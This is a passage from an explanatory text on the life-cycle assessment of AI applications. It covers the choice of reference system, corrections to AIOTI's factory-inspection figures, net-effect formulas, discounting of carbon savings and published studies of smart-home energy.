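| 20 replace an illustrator's work, 300 replace stock photographs and 680 replace nothing | 10.3 kg | +4.7 kg |

The firm's records from the year before would show which assumption is closer to the truth, which is why ETSI's rule on observing users before adoption is useful in practice. Ericsson, the Swedish network equipment maker, warns against making the same mistake with virtual meetings by assuming that everyone who joined online would otherwise have travelled.

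If the functional unit is an image, using "nothing" as the reference breaks the most basic rule of comparative LCA, because a firm with no picture hasn't received the same service as a firm with one. Changing the unit to "running the firm for one year" makes the two cases comparable, but the calculation then leaves out the benefit of having more pictures, so it can't show whether they are worth 4.7 kg. This seems acceptable as long as the omission is stated with the results.

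A reference system in which nobody does the task can still have an environmental burden. For example, a model may check satellite images for illegal logging in a forest that nobody monitored before. If the unit is "one square kilometre of forest for one year", the reference is the unmonitored forest, including the emissions from the trees that loggers would have cut down. The number of those trees is hard to estimate.

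For some general-purpose uses, an analyst may be unable to find out what people would have done without the AI service. In that case, publishing only the first-order burden is better than inventing a reference to produce a net figure.

### When the AI replaces people

In December 2025 AIOTI published an assessment of automated inspection in factories. Cameras photograph products on a conveyor belt, software looks for defects, and a robot arm removes the faulty items. In the reference system, people inspect the products by eye.

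The assessment covers 1,000 inspection stations, each with a camera, a robot arm and an electronic controller. They run 24 hours a day, 261 days a year, for ten years, on German electricity. An arm takes 20.41 seconds per product. AIOTI calculated that a person needs 25.51 seconds, based on a company's web page about one production line where automated inspection had cut the cycle time by 20%. The machines inspect about 11 billion products in ten years, and 1,000 people working at the slower speed would need 12.5 years. AIOTI therefore counted 12.5 years of human work, which is a reasonable way to give both systems the same output.

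It then estimated four burdens for the workers:

- Each hour of work emits 0.41 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, a figure that earlier researchers derived from what workers' households buy.
- Each worker travels 34.4 km a day to work and back, mostly by car, which emits 6.1 kg.
- Each worker uses energy at a rate of 258 W.
- Each worker accounts for about 10 kg of waste a day, which emits another 10 kg.

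AIOTI reported the following results for the whole period, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The last column corrects an error in the signs.

| Item | AIOTI's figure | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Network equipment and its maintenance | +377 | +377 |
| Cameras | +205 | +205 |
| Robot arms | −5,397 | +5,397 |
| Controllers | −1,050 | +1,050 |
| Workers' hourly footprint | −32,103 | −32,103 |
| Commuting | −20,062 | −20,062 |
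| Workers' energy | −9,599 | −9,599 |
| Waste | −26,744 | −26,744 |
| Total | −94,372 | −81,478 |

The robot arms and controllers have to be made and powered only if the factory automates, so they add to emissions. AIOTI counted them as savings, which overstates the total savings by about 12,900 tonnes.

Other problems are harder to correct. The table omits the computer that runs the AI image analysis, although AIOTI lists one among the necessary parts. If it drew 100 W at each station, its electricity would add about 3,000 tonnes. The waste figure corresponds to ten years of work, although AIOTI says it used 12.5 years, which would give about 33,400 tonnes.

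AIOTI also assumes that one worker at each station inspects products for 24 hours and commutes once. With three eight-hour shifts, three people would travel to each station every day, and commuting would emit about 60,200 tonnes. AIOTI therefore underestimates the saving.

AIOTI doesn't present the result as precise. It chose the simplest of L.1480's three depths of assessment, and quotes the standard's warnings that such assessments "are not considered rigorous" and shouldn't be the only basis for a decision. It also notes that the saving depends on whether industry standards accept automated inspection. If they don't, people will have to keep inspecting the products, and the machines will be used in addition to them.

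### Which burdens disappear with the job

Better data would not solve the main problem, which is that AIOTI assumes the workers' burdens disappear when the machines take over.

The clearest case is the 258 W figure, which comes from a study of metabolism and measures the energy a worker's body uses. AIOTI converts it into emissions as if the body ran on German grid electricity, so the calculated emissions from workers' metabolism fall by 79% when AIOTI switches to solar power. But people get this energy from food, and they still eat after losing a job. The hourly footprint is based on household spending, so it probably already includes the food, as well as the car the worker drives to the factory.

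The waste figures come from a survey of industrial waste in Jordan, which divides each sector's waste by its number of employees, so the figures reflect the factories' waste rather than the workers' own. Chemical plants produce 22.6 kg per worker per day and makers of medical equipment 0.3 kg because their products differ. A factory that replaces its inspectors but keeps making the same products will still produce most of this waste. Automation could reduce it by catching defects earlier, but AIOTI didn't measure that.

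The hourly footprint is more debatable, because people who lose their income do buy less. But an assessment that counts this as a benefit credits the AI with making someone poorer. If the inspector finds another job at similar pay, the spending continues and there is no saving. AIOTI calls this item "improved work efficiency", which is also a category in ETSI's general standard, but ETSI's example is using office space efficiently to reduce lighting and air conditioning. That kind of saving is real if robots can work in the dark, but AIOTI has no figure for it.

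Commuting is the source of emissions most likely to disappear, at least for a worker who retires or stays at home, but a worker who takes a job in the next town will still commute. AIOTI mentions that the factory might give the inspectors other work, which could raise emissions, but leaves the estimate to a later release.

The result therefore depends mostly on what the analyst assumes about the workers. Using AIOTI's own figures with the signs corrected:

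| Workers' burdens that disappear | Net effect (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| All four | −81,478 |
| Hourly footprint and commuting | −45,135 |
| Commuting only | −13,032 |
| None | +7,029 |

The last row includes only the burden of the equipment. With three shifts of commuters, the row above it would be about −53,200 tonnes. The last row seems the best starting point for a factory whose inspectors move to other jobs, and the analyst should add any measured savings in lighting, heating and defective products.

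The two systems also have unequal boundaries, because AIOTI includes the household spending of the inspectors but not that of the engineers who install, program and repair the robots. An analyst who includes household spending has to do so for both systems. LCA studies usually leave it out of both and count only what the work itself requires, such as tools, buildings and travel.

AIOTI's next study in the same report avoids the issue. Its reference is automated inspection, which it compares with a newer version that uses an optical network, so neither system includes inspectors. But a factory owner can't use the study to decide whether to automate.

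### Writing and illustration

The same question arises in the best-known comparison of AI and human work, which Tomlinson and co-authors published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024. They estimated that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less than a person in writing a page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less in making an illustration. For the human figures, they assigned each task a share of a person's average annual footprint in proportion to the time it took. An American emits about 15 tonnes a year, or 1.7 kg an hour, so they assigned about 1.4 kg to a page that takes 48 minutes to write.

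This calculation fails as a reference system, though it is a coherent description of how much of a person's life goes into a page. The writer will emit about the same amount in those 48 minutes whether or not a machine writes the page, so the AI can avoid only the burden of the writer's equipment. A 50 W laptop running for 48 minutes uses 0.04 kWh, which at 0.3 kg per kWh emits 12 g, less than a hundredth of the 1.4 kg.

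The AI may still emit less than the laptop, but someone has to prompt it, read the result and correct it. If this takes ten minutes, and the analyst assigns those minutes a share of the person's footprint in the same way, the AI-written page has a footprint of about 285 g before counting any computing. The AI's advantage then falls from a factor of hundreds to about five. Counting only the equipment gives a similar ratio, because the laptop runs for ten minutes instead of 48. Tomlinson and co-authors caution that their figures don't account for rebound effects or for people losing their jobs, and that AI can't substitute for every human task.

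### When the AI replaces heavy computation

Weather forecasting looks like a much easier case, since both systems run on computers and produce similar output. A conventional forecast solves the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. An AI model learns from decades of past weather and produces a forecast far more quickly. When the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own AI model into service in February 2025, it said the model used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast.

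That ratio covers only the forecast step. Most AI weather models start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which a conventional system prepares by combining observations with an earlier forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing this estimate takes 2,000 kWh, the conventional forecast 10,000 kWh and the AI forecast 10 kWh. The complete conventional system then uses 12,000 kWh and the complete AI system 2,010 kWh, about a sixth as much. The analyst should also add a share of the energy used for training to the AI system's total, including the energy for the conventional simulations that reconstructed the past weather from which the model learned.

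The two forecasts also need the same functional unit. An AI model may work on a coarser grid or predict fewer quantities, and a comparison per forecast hides these differences. A fairer unit would specify the area, level of detail, number of days ahead and accuracy.

Even then, the saving exists only if the conventional forecast stops. The European centre introduced its AI model alongside the conventional one. With the figures above, a centre that runs both uses 12,010 kWh, 10 kWh more than before. If it later retires the conventional forecast, it saves the electricity at once, but the manufacturing burden falls only when it replaces its existing supercomputer with a smaller one. Under ETSI's general standard, these savings would count as a reduction in first-order effects, as with AI that replaces web searches.

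The reference system also differs between users. A small national weather service that could never afford a supercomputer may have downloaded forecasts from a larger centre. If it now runs its own AI model, its reference system is downloading those forecasts, and running the model adds to its electricity use however efficient the model is.

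## Calculating the net effect of adding AI

Once an analyst has chosen a reference system and assessed both versions of the application, the net effect is a subtraction. Ligozat and colleagues write it as

$$\Delta(M_2|M_1) = \text{LCA}(M_2) - \text{LCA}(M_1)$$

Here $M_2$ is the application with AI, $M_1$ is the same application without it, and the vertical bar means "compared with". Each LCA produces a list of numbers, one for each impact category. The analyst subtracts the $M_1$ list from the $M_2$ list, carbon from carbon and water from water, so Δ is also a list. A negative entry means that the AI lowers that impact.

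### The gross saving and the AI's own burden

It helps to split the two systems into parts. Let $K$ be the burden of everything that is identical in both, such as the building's walls and radiators. Let $P_1$ be the rest of the reference system, which is mostly the gas it burns, and let $P_2$ be the same part of the building once the AI is running. Let $A$ be the burden of the AI service. Then

$$\Delta = (K + P_2 + A) - (K + P_1) = A - (P_1 - P_2)$$

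The difference $P_1 - P_2$ is the gross saving, so reversing the signs gives

$$-\Delta = (P_1 - P_2) - A$$

In each impact category, the net saving is the gross saving minus the AI service's own burden. The gross saving can be negative. In the self-driving car example, drag from the roof sensor makes the motor use more energy. This extra energy belongs in $P_2$, so it reduces the gross saving, while $A$ covers only the electronics.

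$K$ cancels, so an analyst who wants only the difference doesn't need to know the carbon emissions from making the bricks. But a process cancels only if both systems use the same amount of it. Suppose that making the boiler emitted 600 kg, and that the AI switches it on and off so often that it lasts 12 years instead of 15. The boiler then accounts for 50 kg a year with the AI and 40 kg without it, so the calculation must include the extra 10 kg a year.

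Leaving out $K$ also makes percentages hard to interpret. Suppose a building's heating emits 20,000 kg and the whole building, including construction and lighting, emits 60,000 kg. A net saving of 1,800 kg is then 9% of the heating emissions but 3% of the total. The saving in kilograms is the same in both cases, so it is the safer figure to publish.

### The smart building's result

The figures for the smart building are again invented. Without controls, the heating keeps the building at the same temperature day and night and emits 20,000 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. With the AI, the heating emits 17,000 kg, and the AI service adds the 1,200 kg calculated earlier from its server, thermostats and share of training. A simple timer that turns the heating down at night and at weekends would instead bring emissions to 18,000 kg, including the timer's own.

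| | Emissions (kg a year) | Net effect of choosing the AI instead |
|---|---|---|
| Constant heating | 20,000 | −1,800 |
| Simple timer | 18,000 | +200 |
| AI | 17,000 + 1,200 = 18,200 | |

The AI is better than constant heating and slightly worse than the timer. It saves more gas than the timer, but the extra 1,000 kg saved is less than the 1,200 kg for its own equipment.

All three systems have to provide the same service. Ligozat and colleagues' functional unit for heating specifies a fixed 20 °C, but the AI saves gas by letting empty rooms get colder, so taken literally it doesn't deliver that unit. "Keeping occupied rooms at 20 °C for one year" would allow the comparison, as long as the rooms are warm again when people come back.

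Dividing the AI's burden by the reference emissions gives the saving at which the AI breaks even. Compared with constant heating, the AI must save 6% (1,200 ÷ 20,000) to break even, and it saves 15%. Compared with the timer, it must save 6.7% but saves only 5.6%. The break-even saving rises as the building becomes more efficient. If the owner insulated the walls and constant heating emitted only 8,000 kg, an AI that still saved 15% would avoid exactly the 1,200 kg that it emits. AI heating control can therefore avoid the most emissions in wasteful buildings, where cheaper measures can usually avoid a lot too.

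The earlier variations on the AI service's footprint carry straight through to the net effect:

| Assumption about the AI service | Its burden (kg) | Against constant heating (kg) | Against the timer (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1,200 | −1,800 | +200 |
| Electricity at 0.041 kg per kWh, as in France | 470 | −2,530 | −530 |
| Only 5 buildings use the model, instead of 20 | 1,480 | −1,520 | +480 |
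| The server would be running anyway, with room to spare | 700 | −2,300 | −300 |
| The training figure covered only 4% of the developer's computing | 3,410 | +410 | +2,410 |

The result of the comparison with constant heating holds under every assumption except the last, but the result of the comparison with the timer changes sign twice. The row about the spare server is awkward because it describes the same physical situation as the first row and differs only in the choice between attributional and consequential LCA. If the server will run regardless, installing the AI adds about 700 kg, so the owner could reasonably choose the AI even though an attributional assessment favours the timer.

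Errors in the heating figures also matter, because the net effect is a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose each figure could be wrong by 5%. In the worst case, constant heating really emits 19,000 kg and heating under AI control emits 17,850 kg. The gross saving is then only 1,150 kg, and adding the AI slightly increases total emissions. If both figures share the same error, the result changes much less. A gas meter that reads 5% too high in both years exaggerates the gross saving by about 5%, and the net effect is still about −1,660 kg. This is a good reason to use the same meters and emission factors for both systems.

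### The calculation in L.1480

Following Recommendation L.1480 should give the same −1,800 kg. The second-order effect is −3,000 kg and the first-order effect is +1,200 kg. ITU (2022) calls their sum the net second-order effect, which corresponds to the climate entry of Δ.

The calculation formula is new in ITU's *Enabling the Net Zero transition* (2025), the revised L.1480, which ITU approved on 29 July 2025. As AIOTI describes the method, the analyst takes each effect in the consequence tree, subtracts its emissions in the reference scenario from its emissions in the scenario with the digital product, and adds up the differences with their signs. If $G_i$ stands for the emissions linked to effect $i$, that is

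$$\text{total} = \sum_i \left( G_i^{\text{with}} - G_i^{\text{without}} \right)$$

The sum over first- and second-order effects equals the climate entry of Δ if the tree contains every process that differs between the two scenarios exactly once. If a branch is missing, its effect is counted as zero, and the omission can't be detected from the total.

The study of wind-turbine sensors, which involves no AI, shows how the terms add up. For one onshore turbine over 25 years, AIOTI estimated:

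| Effects | kg CO2e |
|---|---|
| First-order: sensors, data centre, sales support, replacements | +299 |
| Second-order: shorter shutdowns, fewer journeys by technicians | −8,634 |
| Higher-order: what the seller and the operator do with the money they gain | +3,533 |
| Total | −4,802 |

The net second-order effect is the sum of the first two rows, −8,335 kg. It is "net" of the equipment but not of the higher-order effects, which here cancel more than 40% of it. (The saving on journeys is about 400 kg too large. AIOTI estimated that the sensors save 0.87 days of maintenance a year, but counted a full day's travel.)

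ETSI's *Simplified Method for including Uncertainty and Sensitivity Aspects in Calculations* (2025) puts the rebound effect inside the formula:

$$Av = SOE - (FOE + Rb)$$

$Av$ is the avoided impact, $SOE$ the second-order effect, $FOE$ the first-order effect and $Rb$ the rebound. The sign convention is the opposite of the one for Δ, so a positive $Av$ means a net reduction in impact. ETSI calls $Av$ the net second-order effect, but the same document quotes L.1480's definition of that term, which subtracts only the first-order emissions.

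The two versions can differ considerably. In ETSI's example, a German attends a ten-hour business meeting by video in 2030 instead of travelling 356 km each way. The travel would have emitted 69.8 kg and the video equipment emits 0.5 kg, so the net saving under L.1480's definition is 69.3 kg. ETSI then assumes that rebound cancels 30% of this saving and reports 48.5 kg. Anyone who mistook 48.5 kg for the saving under L.1480's definition and subtracted 30% for rebound would be counting rebound twice.

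ETSI also estimates the uncertainty in the result at about ±20 kg. The distance travelled, which it puts at 712 ± 200 km, accounts for 61% of this uncertainty, and the electricity for the video call accounts for almost none. An analyst with limited time should therefore start by improving the estimate of how far people would really have travelled. Similarly, for the smart building, a better estimate of the heating without AI would improve the result more than a better estimate of the thermostats' power. ETSI assumed all the ranges in the example, though, so the 20 kg only illustrates the method.

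### One score or several

L.1480 covers only greenhouse gases. For the smart building, including other environmental impacts could change the decision.

LCA studies often measure metal depletion in grams of antimony equivalent, which weight each metal by how scarce it is relative to antimony. Suppose constant heating accounts for 10 g a year and the timer system for 11 g. With the AI, the heating accounts for 9 g. The AI service accounts for another 30 g because chips and circuit boards contain many scarce metals.

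| Net effect of the AI | Climate change (kg CO2e) | Metals (g antimony equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with constant heating | −1,800 | +29 |
| Compared with the timer | +200 | +28 |

The AI is worse than the timer for both warming and metal depletion, so comparing them doesn't require weighing one impact against the other. Compared with constant heating, the AI causes less warming but more metal depletion, and an LCA can't determine whether that is better overall.

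One way to settle it is to put a price on everything. Bommasani and co-authors proposed a formula of this kind in 2021, in a long report on foundation models. Their version includes social benefits and costs, and Ligozat and colleagues restate it for environmental impacts alone:

$$V(M) = S(M) - E(M) - O(M)$$

$V$ is the value of using model $M$, $S$ is the environmental benefit before counting the AI's own burden, and $E$ is the cost of the energy the model uses. $O$ covers everything else, including chip production, waste and harm to biodiversity. All the terms are in dollars.

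The structure is the same as before. $S$ corresponds to the gross saving and $E + O$ roughly to the burden of the AI service, so $V$ corresponds to −Δ. Ligozat and colleagues write this as an approximation, partly because $O$ also includes third-order impacts, which their own calculation leaves out. A more important difference is that Δ is a list rather than a single number like $V$.

At $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the 1,800 kg that the smart building saves each year are worth $180. If depleting a gram of antimony equivalent costs $2, the metal depletion costs $58 and the AI has a net value of $122 a year. At $10 a gram, the depletion costs $290 and the net value is −$110. The sign changes at about $6.20 a gram, so whether the AI has a net environmental benefit depends on the price assigned to metal depletion.

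Ligozat and colleagues object to a score in dollars because of this arbitrariness. They also worry that adding everything together hides the result that matters most. For a model meant to protect wildlife, people will want to know how many species it helps and how many the factories that make its chips harm. In a single score, the electricity used for training could outweigh the benefit to wildlife, and readers would not know why the model had scored badly. Ligozat and colleagues add that Bommasani and co-authors gave no practical way to calculate the terms.

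The point about hidden results seems right for any published assessment. The complaint about arbitrary exchange rates is weaker once somebody has to make a decision. An owner who replaces constant heating with the AI accepts 29 g of metal depletion to save 1,800 kg of carbon dioxide, and so treats a gram of metal depletion as no worse than 62 kg of carbon dioxide. An owner who refuses to choose a weight and keeps the old heating still implies the opposite judgement.

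Ligozat and colleagues accept that LCA can also combine categories using weights other than prices. A common method first divides each result by the yearly burden of an average person. If that burden were 8,000 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent and 60 g of antimony equivalent, the AI would avoid 0.23 person-years of warming and add 0.48 person-years of metal depletion. With equal weights, the AI would be a bad choice. It would be a good one if climate change had a little more than twice the weight of metal depletion.

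Someone who thinks climate change matters five times as much can decide without defending the exact number. ISO 14044 allows weighting as an optional step, but prohibits it in studies that publicly claim one product is better than another. An analyst can respect both concerns by publishing the separate entries and telling the decision-maker the weight at which the answer changes.

### Savings that arrive later

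The yearly figures for the smart building spread the manufacture of its equipment evenly over the years of use. In reality, most of those emissions come before the AI has saved anything. Xu, Akinci and McComb (2026), in *Toward a Time-Aware Assessment Framework for the Carbon Cost of AI-Enabled Decarbonization*, keep track of when the emissions and the savings occur. For each year $t$, up to a horizon of $H$ years, they record the emissions $S(t)$ that the application avoids and the emissions $C(t)$ that the AI causes. They then calculate

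$$\text{NEPV} = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \frac{S(t) - C(t)}{(1+r)^t}$$

where $r$ is a discount rate. This is the formula that accountants use for the present value of an investment, with tonnes in place of money. At a rate of 3%, a tonne avoided in ten years' time counts as 0.74 tonnes today. With a rate of zero, the result is simply −Δ for climate change over the whole period.

Xu and colleagues used four hypothetical cases to show how timing matters. Two of them are closely matched. In one, an AI controls a building's heating and cooling and saves a steady amount from the first year. In the other, an AI predicts equipment faults and saves nothing until the fifth year, but saves more after that.

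| | Heating and cooling control | Predictive maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| AI emissions at the start | 5 t | 5 t |
| AI emissions each year | 0.5 t | 0.3 t |
| Emissions avoided | 7.5 t a year from year 1 | 12.5 t a year from year 5 |
| Net saving over ten years, undiscounted | 65 t | 67 t |
| Net saving at 3% | 54.7 t | 52.6 t |
| Carbon payback at 3% | 1 year | 5 years |

Predictive maintenance ranks above the alternative without discounting but below it at a discount rate of 3%. The ranking changes at a rate of only 1.34%. Discounting matters less in the other two cases, where an AI that helps to design low-carbon concrete saves a net 112 tonnes and one that plans construction deliveries saves 76 tonnes. The concrete savings come later, but the discount rate would have to exceed 16.5% for the deliveries to rank higher.

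There is disagreement over whether to discount tonnes at all. Xu and colleagues leave the rate to whoever governs the project and take 3% as a reference value from US regulatory guidance. One argument for discounting is that a tonne avoided now prevents warming over the coming decades that a tonne avoided later does not. Another is that early savings are safer, because the owner might scrap the software before year five. One argument against discounting is that carbon dioxide affects the climate for centuries, so a delay of a few years makes little difference to the eventual warming. Another is that the risk of the software not lasting is better handled by estimating it for each project than by discounting every project at the same rate.

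Economists who discount money usually also expect the damage from an extra tonne to grow over time. If the value of avoiding a tonne rises by 2% a year and the discount rate for money is 3%, the effective discount rate for tonnes is about 1%, and predictive maintenance comes out ahead again. The two options are so close that timing doesn't clearly favour either, and the break-even rate shows this better than a result at 3% alone.

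Xu and colleagues also calculate the ratio of discounted tonnes avoided to discounted tonnes emitted by the AI. At a 3% discount rate, the ratio is 8.0 for predictive maintenance and 6.9 for heating and cooling control, even though predictive maintenance has the smaller net saving. They suggest using a minimum ratio to screen projects. Ranking projects by this ratio can mislead, because the effect on the atmosphere depends on tonnes avoided minus tonnes emitted. An AI that emits 0.1 tonnes and avoids 10 has a ratio of 100 but a smaller net saving than either of these projects.

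### Carbon payback

Carbon payback is the time it takes for the savings to equal the AI's emissions so far. For the smart building, the emissions at the start total 2,010 kg: 800 kg for the thermostats, 750 kg for half of the server and 460 kg for five years' share of the training. This total counts the small emissions from disposal as if they came at the start. The AI's electricity use then adds 841 kg a year.

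Compared with constant heating, the AI avoids 3,000 kg a year, or 2,159 kg after subtracting the emissions from its electricity, so it offsets the 2,010 kg in about 11 months. Compared with the timer, it avoids only 1,000 kg a year, or 159 kg after electricity, and it never breaks even, as the yearly result of +200 kg implied. Dividing 2,010 by 159 gives a break-even time of 12.6 years, but this leaves out server replacements. The server lasts four years, so the owner would have replaced it three times by then, adding 750 kg each time. A break-even calculation is reliable only if it includes every replacement due before the break-even date.

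Payback time also doesn't account for what happens afterwards. An AI that reaches payback in one year and is then switched off has a smaller net saving than one that takes five years and runs for twenty. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by using payback time only as a limit and also requiring a positive net saving over the whole period.

Their rule for deciding when to install an AI works less well. It shifts both streams, $S$ and $C$, by the length of the delay and selects the start date with the highest discounted net saving within the horizon. Because a delay changes only the dates, it just moves savings later or past the horizon. For all four of their cases, the rule therefore selects an immediate start at any positive discount rate that leaves the project worthwhile. Good reasons to wait, such as a cleaner grid or more efficient chips, would change $S$ and $C$ themselves, so an analyst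 has to estimate new streams for each start date.

### A laboratory building on a campus

Xu and colleagues apply the method to a larger example, a laboratory building that uses 15 GWh of electricity and 100,000 million British thermal units of heat a year. They assume that an AI that detects faults and adjusts the controls would save 8% of the electricity and 5% of the heat. At emissions of 0.40 kg per kWh for electricity and 53.06 kg per million British thermal units for gas, this avoids 745 tonnes a year, 480 from electricity and 265 from heat. Running the AI in the cloud uses 6,000 kWh a year, which emits 2.4 tonnes. They add an illustrative 100 tonnes for training and installation, and find that the avoided emissions exceed the AI's own within the first year. Dividing the 100 tonnes by the yearly net saving shows that this takes about seven weeks.

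The two sides of this comparison are not equally complete. The 2.4 tonnes cover the electricity for inference but leave out the manufacture of the servers and any new sensors. If the building needed 1,000 new devices like the smart building's thermostats, making and disposing of them would add 2 tonnes a year over ten years, and powering them would add another 7 tonnes a year. The total would then be about 11 tonnes a year, more than four times the original figure. If the building already had suitable sensors, their emissions would be the same with and without AI and would cancel out.

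Even so, the AI's burden hardly affects the conclusion. Spreading the 100 tonnes over ten years brings the total to about 21 tonnes a year, or 0.2% of the laboratory's emissions of 11,300 tonnes. The AI would therefore break even with a saving of 0.2%, compared with 6% for the smart building. The AI looks so good here because the laboratory emits over 500 times as much as the smart building, while its AI emits only about 18 times as much as the smart building's.

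The 8% and 5% savings are what Xu and colleagues call "conservative operational targets", not measurements. The emissions avoided by the AI also depend on the baseline. Suppose a competent engineer could save 6% of the electricity and 4% of the heat by retuning the existing controls. That would avoid 572 of the 745 tonnes, more than three quarters, without any AI. The AI would still be worth installing, but it would avoid only a further 173 tonnes. Xu and colleagues are now applying the framework to buildings at Carnegie Mellon University, where observed data could replace the targets.

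The saving will also shrink as the grid gets cleaner. If the emissions from each kilowatt-hour halved, the same 8% and 5% would avoid 505 tonnes a year instead of 745. Xu and colleagues allow emission factors to change from year to year, although this example keeps them constant. In the gas-heated smart building, a cleaner grid has the opposite effect, because the gas saving stays at 3,000 kg while the AI's electricity emits less. Halving the grid's emissions would cut the AI's emissions by about 420 kg. Compared with the timer, the AI would then go from adding 200 kg to saving about 220 kg.

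## What published assessments count and what they find

Papers on AI for the environment have rarely reported a net effect. While writing their framework, Ligozat and colleagues checked what such papers did report. They started from *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, Rolnick and co-authors' 2019 survey of possible uses of AI against climate change. They concentrated on fields the survey marks as "high leverage" and gave each relevant paper one of six grades. The last column shows what a paper at each grade might report about the invented smart building, compared with constant heating.

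| Grade | Environmental evaluation in the paper | Smart-building equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| a | None | How often the AI correctly predicts an empty room |
| b | A general mention of the gain | Heating causes emissions, so better control should help |
| c | A few words, with no figure or only an indirect estimate | How long the program takes to run |
| d | The energy gain, ignoring the AI service | A saving of 3,000 kg |
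| e | The energy gain, counting the AI service's use phase | A saving of 2,159 kg |
| f | A full comparison of two LCAs | A saving of 1,800 kg, with separate results for metals and other impacts |

All the papers concerned ways to tackle climate change, but about half had no environmental evaluation. Many others gave only a distant proxy, such as the program's running time. A few estimated an environmental gain, mostly in energy, but none counted the impact of the AI service itself, so no paper reached grade e or f.

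A paper's grade can change whether it reports a saving or an increase. Compared with the simple timer, the smart building would save 1,000 kg in a grade d paper and add 200 kg in a grade f paper.

The papers date from 2019 or earlier and come from a single survey, which may have cited many of them for a technique rather than an environmental result. Only 20 used deep learning. The others probably needed less computing, so leaving out its impact would have mattered less, but their sensors and other devices still had to be made and powered.

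### Later reviews

A much larger review suggests the emphasis hasn't changed much. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) examined 523 studies of AI's environmental impacts, from searches that ran to the end of 2024. Energy use and carbon dioxide accounted for 72% of the sample. Fewer than 5% of the studies dealt with water.

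Overall, 82% of the studies presented AI's impacts as positive and 8% as negative. The result depends heavily on what a study looked at:

| Level of the impacts | Share of studies | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | about 31% | 69% |
| Applications | 58% | 92% |
| Wider systems | 11% | 53% |

(The 31% is what remains after subtracting the other two shares.)

These percentages are shares of papers and don't measure the size of the savings. A study of a smart grid that saves 1% and one that saves 20% both count as positive, and either could have left out the AI's own burden. Luna Carmeno and colleagues suggest that the findings are optimistic partly because researchers use narrow system boundaries and often study applications designed to help the environment. Their review didn't repeat the six-grade test, so it doesn't establish how many recent papers subtract the AI service's own burden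 from the savings.

Vakalis, Hellwig and colleagues found in *Challenges and Opportunities of Internet-of-Things in Occupant-Centric Building Operations* that analysts had traditionally treated the environmental burden of building automation as negligible. They also found that assessments largely ignored the hardware that runs AI and the data centres that house it.

Lack of data is part of the reason. In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) examined language model use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. In May 2025, only 2% of use, measured in tokens, went to models with directly disclosed environmental data, while 84% went to models whose developers had disclosed neither environmental data nor enough other information to estimate their impact. An analyst has to guess to complete a grade f assessment of an application that relies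 on one of these models.

### A thermostat that learns when people are at home

A 2020 study by Bracquené, De Bock and Duflou went further than those in the 2021 review. It assessed a heating control that predicts when residents will be home and adjusts the thermostat. According to Ligozat and colleagues, the assessment covered the thermostats' whole life cycle but not the computing needed to learn the occupancy model. The three researchers found that the energy needed for the devices would almost always be less than the energy saved.

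This study includes making the thermostats, which is more of the hardware than grade e requires, but it leaves out part of the AI, so it doesn't fit any of the six grades exactly.

The omission may not matter much, because a model that predicts when one household is at home can be small. In the worked example, even a share of the 9.2 tonnes from training added only 92 kg a year for a whole building. The more important uncertainty is whether real residents save as much as a calculation predicts. Bracquené also took part in a trial in an occupied student residence, which De Bock, Auquilla and colleagues describe in *The energy saving potential of retrofitting a smart heating system*. Such a trial can measure the gross saving, unlike a life-cycle inventory of the thermostat.

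### How much heating must a smart home save?

Some of the most detailed net figures come from studies of smart homes, though a "smart" system doesn't always use machine learning. In *Environmental saving potentials of a smart home system*, Pohl, Frick and colleagues (2021) compared smart heating in a German flat with average non-smart heating. They surveyed 375 users to find out which devices a typical system contains. The functional unit was monitoring and controlling a 110 m² flat for five years, and the boundary covered making and running the devices but not disposing of them.

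They didn't measure the heating saving. They assumed 2%, 4%, 6%, 10% or 20% and calculated the consequences. Tippe, Wigger and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising user behaviour*, a review of ten life-cycle assessments of smart homes, give the results for two of the scenarios:

| Assumed heating saving | Net climate saving over five years | Carbon payback |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 381 kg | 2.4 years |
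| 20% | 3,423 kg | 6 months |

These figures are enough to work out the system's own emissions. The extra 14 percentage points of saving avoid another 3,042 kg, so each point avoids about 217 kg over five years. A 6% saving therefore avoids about 1,304 kg. Only 381 kg of that is net, so the system itself must emit about 920 kg. The payback time implies that making the devices emits roughly 350 kg and running them emits roughly 115 kg a year.

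The break-even saving is then about 4.2%. Pohl and colleagues give a minimum of 6%, apparently because that is the lowest saving in their five scenarios that reduces net emissions. With a 4% saving, the flat's emissions would rise by about 50 kg over the five years. For primary energy, which includes the fuel used to generate electricity, the same method gives a break-even saving of about 5%.

For two other impact categories, depletion of mineral resources and toxicity to ecosystems, the smart home made things worse.

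It is uncertain whether any given German household would save 4.2%. In a 2022 follow-up study, Pohl and co-authors estimated the yearly effect on emissions per person, including some rebound. Tippe and colleagues report that the results ranged from a reduction of 991 kg to an increase of 804 kg. The average was a reduction of 35 kg, with a standard deviation of 240 kg, and emissions fell in only 55% of cases.

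### When more sensors make things worse

Two Finnish studies reached less favourable results. In 2015 Louis and co-authors assumed that an energy management system would cut an average four-person household's energy consumption by 12%. They counted the system's manufacturing, use and disposal and found that the savings didn't offset its environmental burden within five years.

*Life cycle impact assessment of home energy management systems (HEMS)* (Louis and Pongrácz, 2017) compares different amounts of equipment. A smart meter caused 14.8 kg of emissions a year, while a full system caused 78 to 114 kg, depending on the number of residents. The paper concludes that installing a lot of technology may be counterproductive because the sensors use so much electricity.

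A 2013 Dutch study by van Dam and co-authors found more favourable results. All the systems assessed recovered the energy invested in them within two years if residents saved 2% to 10% of their energy use, and the simplest system did so first. In a scenario where residents saved 8% for six months, then 4% for a year, and then returned to their old habits, the systems still broke even on energy because the largest savings came early.

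These studies aren't directly comparable because they cover different equipment and use different measures of impact. The results also depend on whether a household saves gas or electricity. Tippe and colleagues found that the choice of method can change results by several orders of magnitude.

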